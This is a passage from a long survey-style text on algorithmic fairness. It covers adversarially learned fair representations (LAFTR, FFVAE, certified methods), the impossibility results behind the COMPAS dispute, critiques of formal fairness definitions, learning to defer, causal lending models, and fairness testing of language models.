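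For statistical parity, the adversary's score is the share of group A it identifies correctly, plus the share of group B it identifies correctly, minus 1. Measuring accuracy separately for each group matters when the groups differ in size. If 90% of people belong to A, an adversary that always predicts "A" is right 90% of the time but has learned nothing, and its score is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

This score leads to a short proof. Take any classifier g that outputs 1 for "accept" and 0 for "refuse", and suppose it accepts A at least as often as B. Let the adversary be h = 1 − g, so it guesses A (0) for everyone g accepts and B (1) for everyone g refuses. Writing E_A and E_B for averages over the two groups, its score is

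E_A[g] + E_B[1 − g] − 1 = E_A[g] − E_B[g],

which is exactly the disparity of g. The best adversary scores at least as high as this one, so its score is an upper bound on the disparity of every possible classifier. (If g favours B, take h = g.) With acceptance rates of 60% and 40%, this adversary is right about 60% of each group and scores 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, the same as the disparity. The best possible score is the total variation distance between the two groups' codes.

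For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome. Its total score is the sum of separate scores for people with each outcome, and the best total bounds the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates.

### What LAFTR achieved in tests

To simulate selling encoded data to a vendor, Madras and colleagues trained an encoder, froze it, and trained a new classifier on its output without any fairness constraint. On the Adult data (over 40,000 rows), they tried adversary scores designed for statistical parity, equalized odds, and equal opportunity, the last of which equalizes only one of the two error rates. When they required low disparity under one of these definitions, the score designed for it generally gave the best accuracy. They attribute the uneven results at higher disparity to unstable training.

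They then tested LAFTR on new tasks, using Heritage Health records of more than 60,000 patients. The protected attribute was age, split at 70. They trained the encoder for equalized odds on the Charlson index, a measure of a patient's risk of dying in the next several years. New classifiers predicted whether each patient had filed an insurance claim for each of ten common groups of conditions. LAFTR gave the lowest disparity on seven of the ten tasks, with slightly lower accuracy than the other methods.

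The disparities below are averages of the task-by-task figures from Madras and colleagues. The last column shows the accuracy of a new classifier trained to guess the age group from the codes.

| Data given to the new classifier | Average equalized-odds disparity | Age group recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.261 | not reported |
| Codes from an ordinary network | 0.244 | 78.7% |
| Codes from a network penalised for unfair predictions | 0.232 | 78.4% |
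| Codes trained against an adversary that sees only predictions and true outcomes | 0.249 | 78.6–78.7% |
| LAFTR codes | 0.158 | 76.1% |

Making one classifier fair did little to improve fairness on later tasks, and the adversary helped much more when it had access to the codes. Madras and colleagues reported that LAFTR improved on the original records by about 20% on average, but their figures for the ten tasks give an average of about 40%. Some large disparities remained, including one of 0.439.

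The attacker's 76.1% accuracy is only slightly better than always guessing the larger age group, which would be right about 74% of the time. Even so, it implies a group-averaged score of at least 0.08, so a malicious vendor could treat the age groups differently by at least 8 percentage points. Some leakage is legitimate, because equalized odds lets the codes reveal age to the extent that the Charlson index does. For the same reason, the theorem covers equalized odds only for the Charlson index. On the ten new tasks, the evidence for LAFTR is purely experimental. Madras (2018) listed the limits of fair transfer among the open questions at the end of his conference talk.

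### FFVAE: dropping attributes on demand

A LAFTR encoder hides the attribute its designer chose before training. If one vendor must ignore sex, another must ignore age, and a third must ignore both, the data owner needs three encoders. Five protected attributes could require up to 31 encoders, one for each combination. Creager, Madras and five colleagues, including Pitassi and Zemel, addressed this problem in 2019 with the Flexibly Fair Variational Autoencoder (FFVAE). Creager's thesis presents it in the same chapter as LAFTR.

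A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record into a short random code and learns to reconstruct the record from it. FFVAE divides the code into one number for each protected attribute and a remainder for everything else. The training objective rewards accurate prediction of each attribute from its own number and penalises any statistical dependence between the parts. The data owner can then hide sex by deleting its number or replacing it with noise, or hide sex and age together by doing the same with both numbers, without retraining the model. Once training is over, the encoder does not require anyone's protected attributes.

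The method works only as well as it separates the parts, and it cannot cleanly separate correlated attributes. If age and disability are related in the population, two numbers that predict them perfectly must also be related, so deleting one leaves some of its information in the other. The designer has to accept either less accurate numbers or some leakage.

### Can any vendor safely use the data?

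In their lecture, Pitassi and Zemel assume a vendor that nobody can audit, so the data owner needs a guarantee that covers every classifier the vendor might train.

LAFTR's theorem provides a guarantee only if the adversary is the best possible. A real adversary is a network of limited size that may be poorly trained, and in LAFTR's experiments it had a single hidden layer. The data owner needs an upper limit on how much the codes reveal, but the adversary's score gives only a lower limit, because a stronger attacker may find more.

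Even a perfect adversary cannot prevent a loss of accuracy when the groups differ in their base rates, the shares of people with the positive outcome. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under statistical parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates. This is because a group's acceptance rate can differ from its base rate by no more than its error rate, and statistical parity requires both groups to have the same acceptance rate. In the earlier lending example, where the two groups repay at rates of 60% and 30%, the error rates must add up to at least 30%, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more.

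In the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn over $50,000, so the theorem's minimum combined error is 19.7%. Zhao and Gordon's classifier already had a combined error of 27.5% without fairness training. Adversarial training cut its disparity from 18.9 to 3.2 percentage points, while overall error rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. When the adversary's weight was ten times larger, error rose to 20.1% and disparity fell only to 2.8 points. Most of the reduction in disparity in this case added little error, and a data owner can learn little from the theorem about how much accuracy they will lose.

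They also proved that hiding the group can help to equalise error rates, provided that the best decision rules for the two groups are similar. The experiment gave little support for this. The gap in error rates was 11.5 percentage points without the adversary and 11.2 when the adversary had its largest weight.

A more basic limit concerns tasks and populations that the designer did not foresee. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner and colleagues (2021) proved that no representation can guarantee fairness for every task, and they answered "no" to the two main open questions in the FFVAE paper. A small example shows how equalized odds can fail. Suppose a representation sorts people into two cells, each holding 50 of the 100 people in group A and 50 of the 100 in group B, so a person's cell reveals nothing about their group. A vendor accepts everyone in cell 1. For its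 task, 40 of the 50 qualified members of A are in cell 1, but only 10 of the 50 qualified members of B are. The vendor therefore accepts half of each group, but 80% of the qualified people in A and only 20% of those in B.

Statistical parity depends on the population but not on the task. If a university uses the same two cells, and 70% of applicants from A and 30% of those from B fall into cell 1, accepting only the applicants in that cell creates a disparity of 40 percentage points. Lechner and colleagues conclude that a fairness guarantee requires access to the data distribution on which the classifier will be used. Definitions that involve true outcomes also require access to those outcomes. Most earlier papers that reported success had assumed such access.

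*Fair Representation* (2021) gives a more favourable result for a narrower set of tasks. If a representation hides group membership and predicts the outcome well, it approximately satisfies seven group definitions of fairness at once. The two cells predict the outcome poorly, since half of the people in each are qualified. The definitions can hold exactly only when base rates are equal, because if a representation determines the outcome but reveals nothing about the group, the outcome rate can't differ between groups.

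Other researchers replaced the trained adversary with a certificate, a calculated upper limit on the disparity of any classifier. In *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2022), Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev use invertible encoders, which let them calculate how likely each code is in each group and therefore how well the best adversary could do. This requires a good estimate of the original data's distribution. FARE, which Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues published in 2023, avoids that estimate by allowing only a limited number of codes. The data owner counts how often each group receives each code and uses standard statistics to calculate a limit that holds with high probability. FARE is similar to the 2013 prototypes, except that the vendor never sees a list of probabilities that could reveal more than the prototype itself.

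Certificates still apply only to the population that supplied the data. As of 2026, a data owner can guarantee statistical parity whichever vendor uses the data, provided the population stays the same, but cannot guarantee equalized odds for tasks not yet specified. The owner must also decide how much accuracy to give up. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2023) offers algorithms that find the best available combinations of fairness and accuracy, so the owner can make that choice openly.

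Since LAFTR, Pitassi, Zemel and David Madras have turned to evaluating finished predictors. Pitassi and Zemel worked with Jake Snell and others on limiting how often a predictor makes serious errors, and the ML Anthology page *Madras, David* lists a 2025 paper on the difficulty of interpreting fairness evaluations that report results by group.

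## Can fairness be defined mathematically? The debate at FAccT and after

When "Fairness Through Awareness" came out, researchers on algorithmic fairness had no regular meeting of their own. Moritz Hardt, one of the paper's five authors, and Solon Barocas organised the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) in 2014. The workshops led to a full conference, FAT*, which first met in New York in 2018. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery the next year and has been called FAccT since 2021. Chouldechova and Roth wrote in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) that the subject had grown from a "niche topic" into a major subfield in two years.

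The 2012 and 2013 papers supplied much of the subject's vocabulary, though Chouldechova and Roth trace the subject itself back at least to 2008. Their report, which summarises a workshop of about fifty experts, uses the 2012 paper as its first example of an individual definition of fairness and has a section on fair representations. The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) cites the 2012 paper along with later Toronto work. In spring 2026, a Harvard course on economics and computation was still teaching the Lipschitz condition and the linear program almost exactly as they appear in the 2012 paper.

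Pitassi's own influence is harder to trace than that of her papers, because citations don't separate her contribution from her coauthors'. In the Harvard lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning*, de Raaij (2026) credits Cynthia Dwork with a pivotal role in differential privacy and fair algorithms but does not mention Pitassi. The omission is partly due to convention, since citations shorten the 2012 paper's five names to "Dwork et al."

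### Why the definitions conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the score had labelled 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, because black and white defendants with high scores reoffended at about the same rate.

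Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, no score can meet both standards. Let p be a group's base rate, here the share who reoffend. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag. Then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

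If precision and miss rate are equal across groups but p is not, the false positive rates have to differ. A made-up example with 1,000 people in each group shows why:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

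In Chouldechova's Florida data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and miss rates were the same for both groups, her equation would give black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual gap was wider because the miss rates also differed, at 28.0% for black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions. The first, calibration, requires, for example, that 30% of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3 reoffend. The other two require that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too.

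The proof starts from calibration, which makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Let y be the average score of reoffenders in the group and x that of everyone else. Then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x = p(1 + x − y). If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation can hold for both only if 1 + x − y = 0. Then x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. So the three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, and that the result applies to human decision-makers too.

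The lender in the earlier example, which satisfies equalized odds, runs into the same conflict. It approves 52 applicants in group A, of whom 48 (92%) would repay, and 31 in group B, of whom only 24 (77%) would. Anyone who relies on its approvals therefore has a reason to trust them less for members of group B.

### What each definition assumes about the data

These theorems take the recorded outcomes as given. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) asked how well such records reflect people. They distinguish a "construct space" of qualities a decision should be based on, such as an applicant's perseverance, from an "observed space" of measurements, such as a score on a perseverance survey. Their definition of fairness, adapted from the 2012 paper, requires similar decisions for people who are close in the construct space, but an algorithm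 has access only to the observed space.

Suppose measurement changes the distance between any two people by at most ρ. A rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition on the measurements then guarantees only that D ≤ d + ρ, where D is the difference between two people's chances of each outcome and d is the distance between their real qualities. Two equally able applicants could therefore have chances of admission that differ by as much as 1 percentage point if ρ is 0.01, or 50 percentage points if ρ is 0.5.

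Friedler and coauthors describe two worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the data reflect people's abilities with little distortion, so individual fairness on the measured data is enough. Under "we're all equal", the groups have similar abilities, so any large difference between them in the data comes from biased measurement, and equal outcomes for the groups make sense. Binns uses this distinction to explain why individual and group fairness need not conflict. A designer can express either worldview through a similarity metric or a group definition.

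*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that the true outcome is usually unmeasurable, so data alone cannot settle which worldview is right. The base rates of 50% and 20% in the table could come from two groups that reoffend equally often, if police arrest every reoffender in the first group but only 40% of those in the second. Chouldechova's equation would still hold for arrests, but the base rates of actual reoffending would be equal, so the conflict would disappear for that outcome.

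### The case against formal definitions

Two of those three authors, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, later helped write the best-known critique of the field's methods, *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). The paper argues that fairness belongs to whole institutions, such as a court system, and that a definition covering only an algorithm's inputs and outputs leaves out what determines whether people are treated fairly.

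Their main example is a judge who uses a risk score. Suppose a score flags 30% of defendants in each of two groups, and a judge detains everyone flagged in one group but only half of those flagged in the other. The score satisfies statistical parity, yet the detention rates are 30% and 15%. Judges may also change how they work once they have a score, and a tool built for one court may not suit another.

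Their legal argument is harder to answer by enlarging the model. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal. The outcome is the same in both cases, so a definition based on outcomes cannot distinguish them. They add that societies keep arguing about what counts as discrimination, and that anyone who writes one answer into software takes a side. They also say that the right decision is sometimes not to build the tool.

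*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) starts from the data instead. Social scientists distinguish a concept, such as the risk of reoffending, from the way they measure it. COMPAS defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", which counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. Some US health systems chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs. Patients with poor access to care cost less for the same illness, and in one such system only 18% of the patients selected were Black. A fairness test that used cost as the true outcome could miss this disparity.

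Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness as "essentially contested", meaning that people hold conflicting ideas of it and measurement cannot settle which is right. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica wanted both groups to bear the burden of mistakes equally, and Northpointe wanted a score to mean the same thing for everyone. This is a disagreement about values, and they argue that conducting it in mathematics hides the choice from the defendants it affects. They object on similar grounds to the 2012 paper's suggestion that the similarity metric reflect the best approximation "as agreed upon by society", which overlooks how hard such an agreement would be to reach and test.

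Ben Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) draws on the legal distinction between formal and substantive equality. Formal equality requires a procedure to treat people alike at the moment of decision. Substantive equality also concerns why the groups arrived there in different positions and how the decision will affect them. For pretrial detention, Green would try to change the conditions that produce different base rates and reduce the harm that follows from a high score. If a high score led to help with getting to court rather than to detention, unequal false positive rates would matter much less, though the theorem would still hold.

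### What the defenders reply

Defenders answer that a formal definition makes assumptions explicit. Friedler and coauthors wrote that they aimed to "make the embedded value systems transparent". The COMPAS dispute partly supports them. Because each side had a precise standard, outsiders could check both claims and then prove that the standards conflict, which nobody could have done with an undefined word like "unbiased".

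The people who proved the theorems did not claim that mathematics settles what fairness is, either. Chouldechova calls it "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, treats formal criteria as "mere candidates" for what some people consider fair in some contexts, and prefers to ask what a designer assumes about how the data arose. Selbst and colleagues say that avoiding the formalism they criticise does not require rejecting mathematical solutions.

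This is a good answer to the charge that definitions are useless, but a weaker one to Jacobs and Wallach, because only people who can read equations can see the assumptions in them, and defendants usually have no say in which equation a court adopts.

Pitassi has addressed some of these points in teaching. In *Introduction to Fairness* (2019), slides from the start of a graduate course in Toronto, Pitassi and Zemel tell students that measurement "involves subjective choices" and that "objective measures may be biased too". They ask what "creditworthiness" or a "good employee" is, and they warn of feedback loops, such as predictive policing that sends more officers to areas already recorded as high-crime. Their goal is still an engineering one, to find and reduce bias at every stage from data to decision. Because the slides are joint work, they do not show where her views might differ from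 Zemel's.

### Learning to defer

Some of the Toronto group's own papers had already begun to widen the model. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, consider a program that can either decide a case or pass it to a human, as a risk score might leave some bail decisions to a judge. Earlier methods, called rejection learning, pass on the cases where the program is unsure, at a fixed cost per case. Learning to defer replaces that fixed cost with the human's expected error on the case:

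total loss = Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ) × (program's loss on case i) + sᵢ × (human's loss on case i)],

where sᵢ is 1 if the program passes case i and 0 if it decides.

Suppose the program has a 0.7 probability of being right on each of two cases, while the human has a probability of 0.9 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Passing both cases to the human gives 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 correct decisions on average, and passing neither also gives 1.4. Passing only the first gives 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. Rejection learning cannot separate the two cases, because the program is equally unsure about both. It is equivalent to learning to defer only if the human is equally good at every case. To make the combined decisions fairer, the designer can add a penalty for differences in error rates between groups.

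Madras and his coauthors tested the method on COMPAS records, with race as the protected attribute, and on Heritage Health records, with age as the protected attribute. They had no data on real decision-makers, so they trained a second network to stand in for the human and gave it extra information. Its error rate was 24% on COMPAS and 16% on the health data, compared with 29% and 21% for an ordinary classifier. They also made a strongly biased stand-in and an inconsistent one whose decisions they flipped 30% of the time for younger defendants or male patients.

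With the accurate stand-in, learning to defer gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than rejection learning. It kept that advantage with the biased stand-in, partly by passing on cases from the two groups at different rates. With the inconsistent stand-in, the program passed on more cases from the subgroup the stand-in judged well, and the best pairings of program and stand-in were more accurate than either the stand-in or an ordinary classifier alone. These gains did not reduce accuracy for the subgroup where it was lowest.

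The method answers the objection about judges because it measures fairness after the human has acted, but the experiments testing it were less realistic. On COMPAS, the stand-in for the judge was given extra data on whether the defendant later reoffended violently, which no judge could know. The stand-ins also decided the same way however many cases they received, while a real judge who sees only the hard cases may start to decide differently.

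### Modelling what happens after the decision

The next step was to model causes. *Fairness through Causal Awareness* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018), presented at the same 2019 conference as the critique by Selbst and his coauthors, treated the protected attribute as a possible cause of both past decisions and their outcomes. Its model estimated the effects of decisions better than models that did not treat the attribute this way.

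*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) extended this to effects over time. It uses structural causal models, in which an equation determines each quantity from its causes. To estimate a new policy's effects, the analyst replaces the equation for the old policy and keeps the others unchanged.

Their lending example comes from earlier work by Lydia Liu and others. Each applicant belongs to a group and has a credit score, and the bank approves or refuses a loan. The score rises if the applicant repays, falls if they default and stays the same if they get no loan. In this model, generous lending can hurt the people it is meant to help. Suppose repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150. For someone with a 60% chance of repaying, a loan lowers the score by 15 points on average (0.6 × 75 − 0.4 × 150 = −15).

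A bank that wants to evaluate a new policy has a further problem, because its records show repayment only for people who received loans. One remedy is to predict the missing results from the available ones, but the predictions are poor for low scores, where the bank rarely lent. Creager and colleagues use a "doubly robust" estimate, which for each applicant equals

f + (C/P)(u − f).

Here f is the predicted profit and u is the actual profit. C is 1 if the bank's past decision matches what the new policy would do and 0 otherwise, and P is the probability of a match. If such applicants had a one-in-four chance of a match, the bank counts each prediction error it can observe four times, to account for the three it cannot observe. In simulations, this estimate had lower error for both groups and led to better lending policies. But the simulated data came from the assumed causal model, so the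 simulations could not test what happens when that model is wrong.

They also simulated a credit bureau that raises every score below 600 to 600. This helps more minority applicants get loans. But when the bank's threshold for that group was below 600, the group's average outcome got worse, because the bank lent to people who looked creditworthy but were unlikely to repay. A bank bound by statistical parity was more sensitive to the change than one that equalized approval rates among people who would repay.

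In a final test, they wrongly assumed that repayment depends only on the score and not on the group, and let the error build up over several rounds of lending. The bank's profits hardly changed, but the predicted effects on each group, which matter most for fairness, did. Chouldechova and Roth had made a similar complaint, calling most earlier models of long-term effects "brittle".

These papers partly address the criticism that formal work ignores people and consequences. They do less about measurement, since they still treat recorded arrests and credit data as the outcomes to predict. Causal models also raise a new dispute about how to represent race. The lending model has an arrow from race to credit score, and a footnote acknowledges the criticism that society assigns race to people, so a model should not treat it as a trait that causes their position. Even a complete causal model does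 not settle who should choose the definition of fairness or whether a court should use a score at all.

### Fairness in language models

Nearly all of this work assumes a known decision, such as a loan, about people whose groups are on record, but a large language model answers open-ended requests from anyone. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2025), Jacy Anthis and colleagues reviewed the main formal frameworks, including group fairness and fair representations, and argued that each one either does not extend logically to such a system or is infeasible in practice. One reason is the number of possible combinations of populations, uses and protected attributes. Ten protected attributes alone can be combined in 1,023 ways. Their argument is practical, unlike the impossibility theorems of Chouldechova and Kleinberg, and does not rule out testing a model in one specific use, which they recommend.

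In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang and colleagues echo the 2012 paper's title and its argument against ignoring group membership. Many tests of language models penalise any difference in how a model treats groups, but a model asked who is subject to the US military draft should distinguish men from women, because the law does. Wang and her colleagues wrote 16,000 questions covering eight such situations and tested ten models on them. They found that common methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognising when a difference matters.

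Measurement is a problem here too. Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's tests to that practice, examining whether the grades are stable and capture the quality they are supposed to measure. Anthis and colleagues hope that AI-assisted evaluation will let fairness testing keep up with the number of uses, but this will work only if the grades pass those tests.

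De Raaij ends the lecture notes by observing that researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness without converging on one, whereas they broadly agree on differential privacy. Creager, now at the University of Waterloo, has taken up a different approach, in which people affected by a system try to change it themselves. In 2025 he was lead organizer of a workshop on "algorithmic collective action", in which many users coordinate changes to the data they supply so that a model learns to treat them better. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, presented at FAccT in 2026, he and three coauthors found that collective action is harder when the company trains its model with differential privacy. How much harder depends on the size of the group and the strength of the privacy guarantee.

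Differential privacy lets one person change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, and k people acting together by at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, ten people can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, while fifty could in principle make it about 148 times as likely. The noise that protects each person therefore also prevents a small group from doing much to change how the model treats them.
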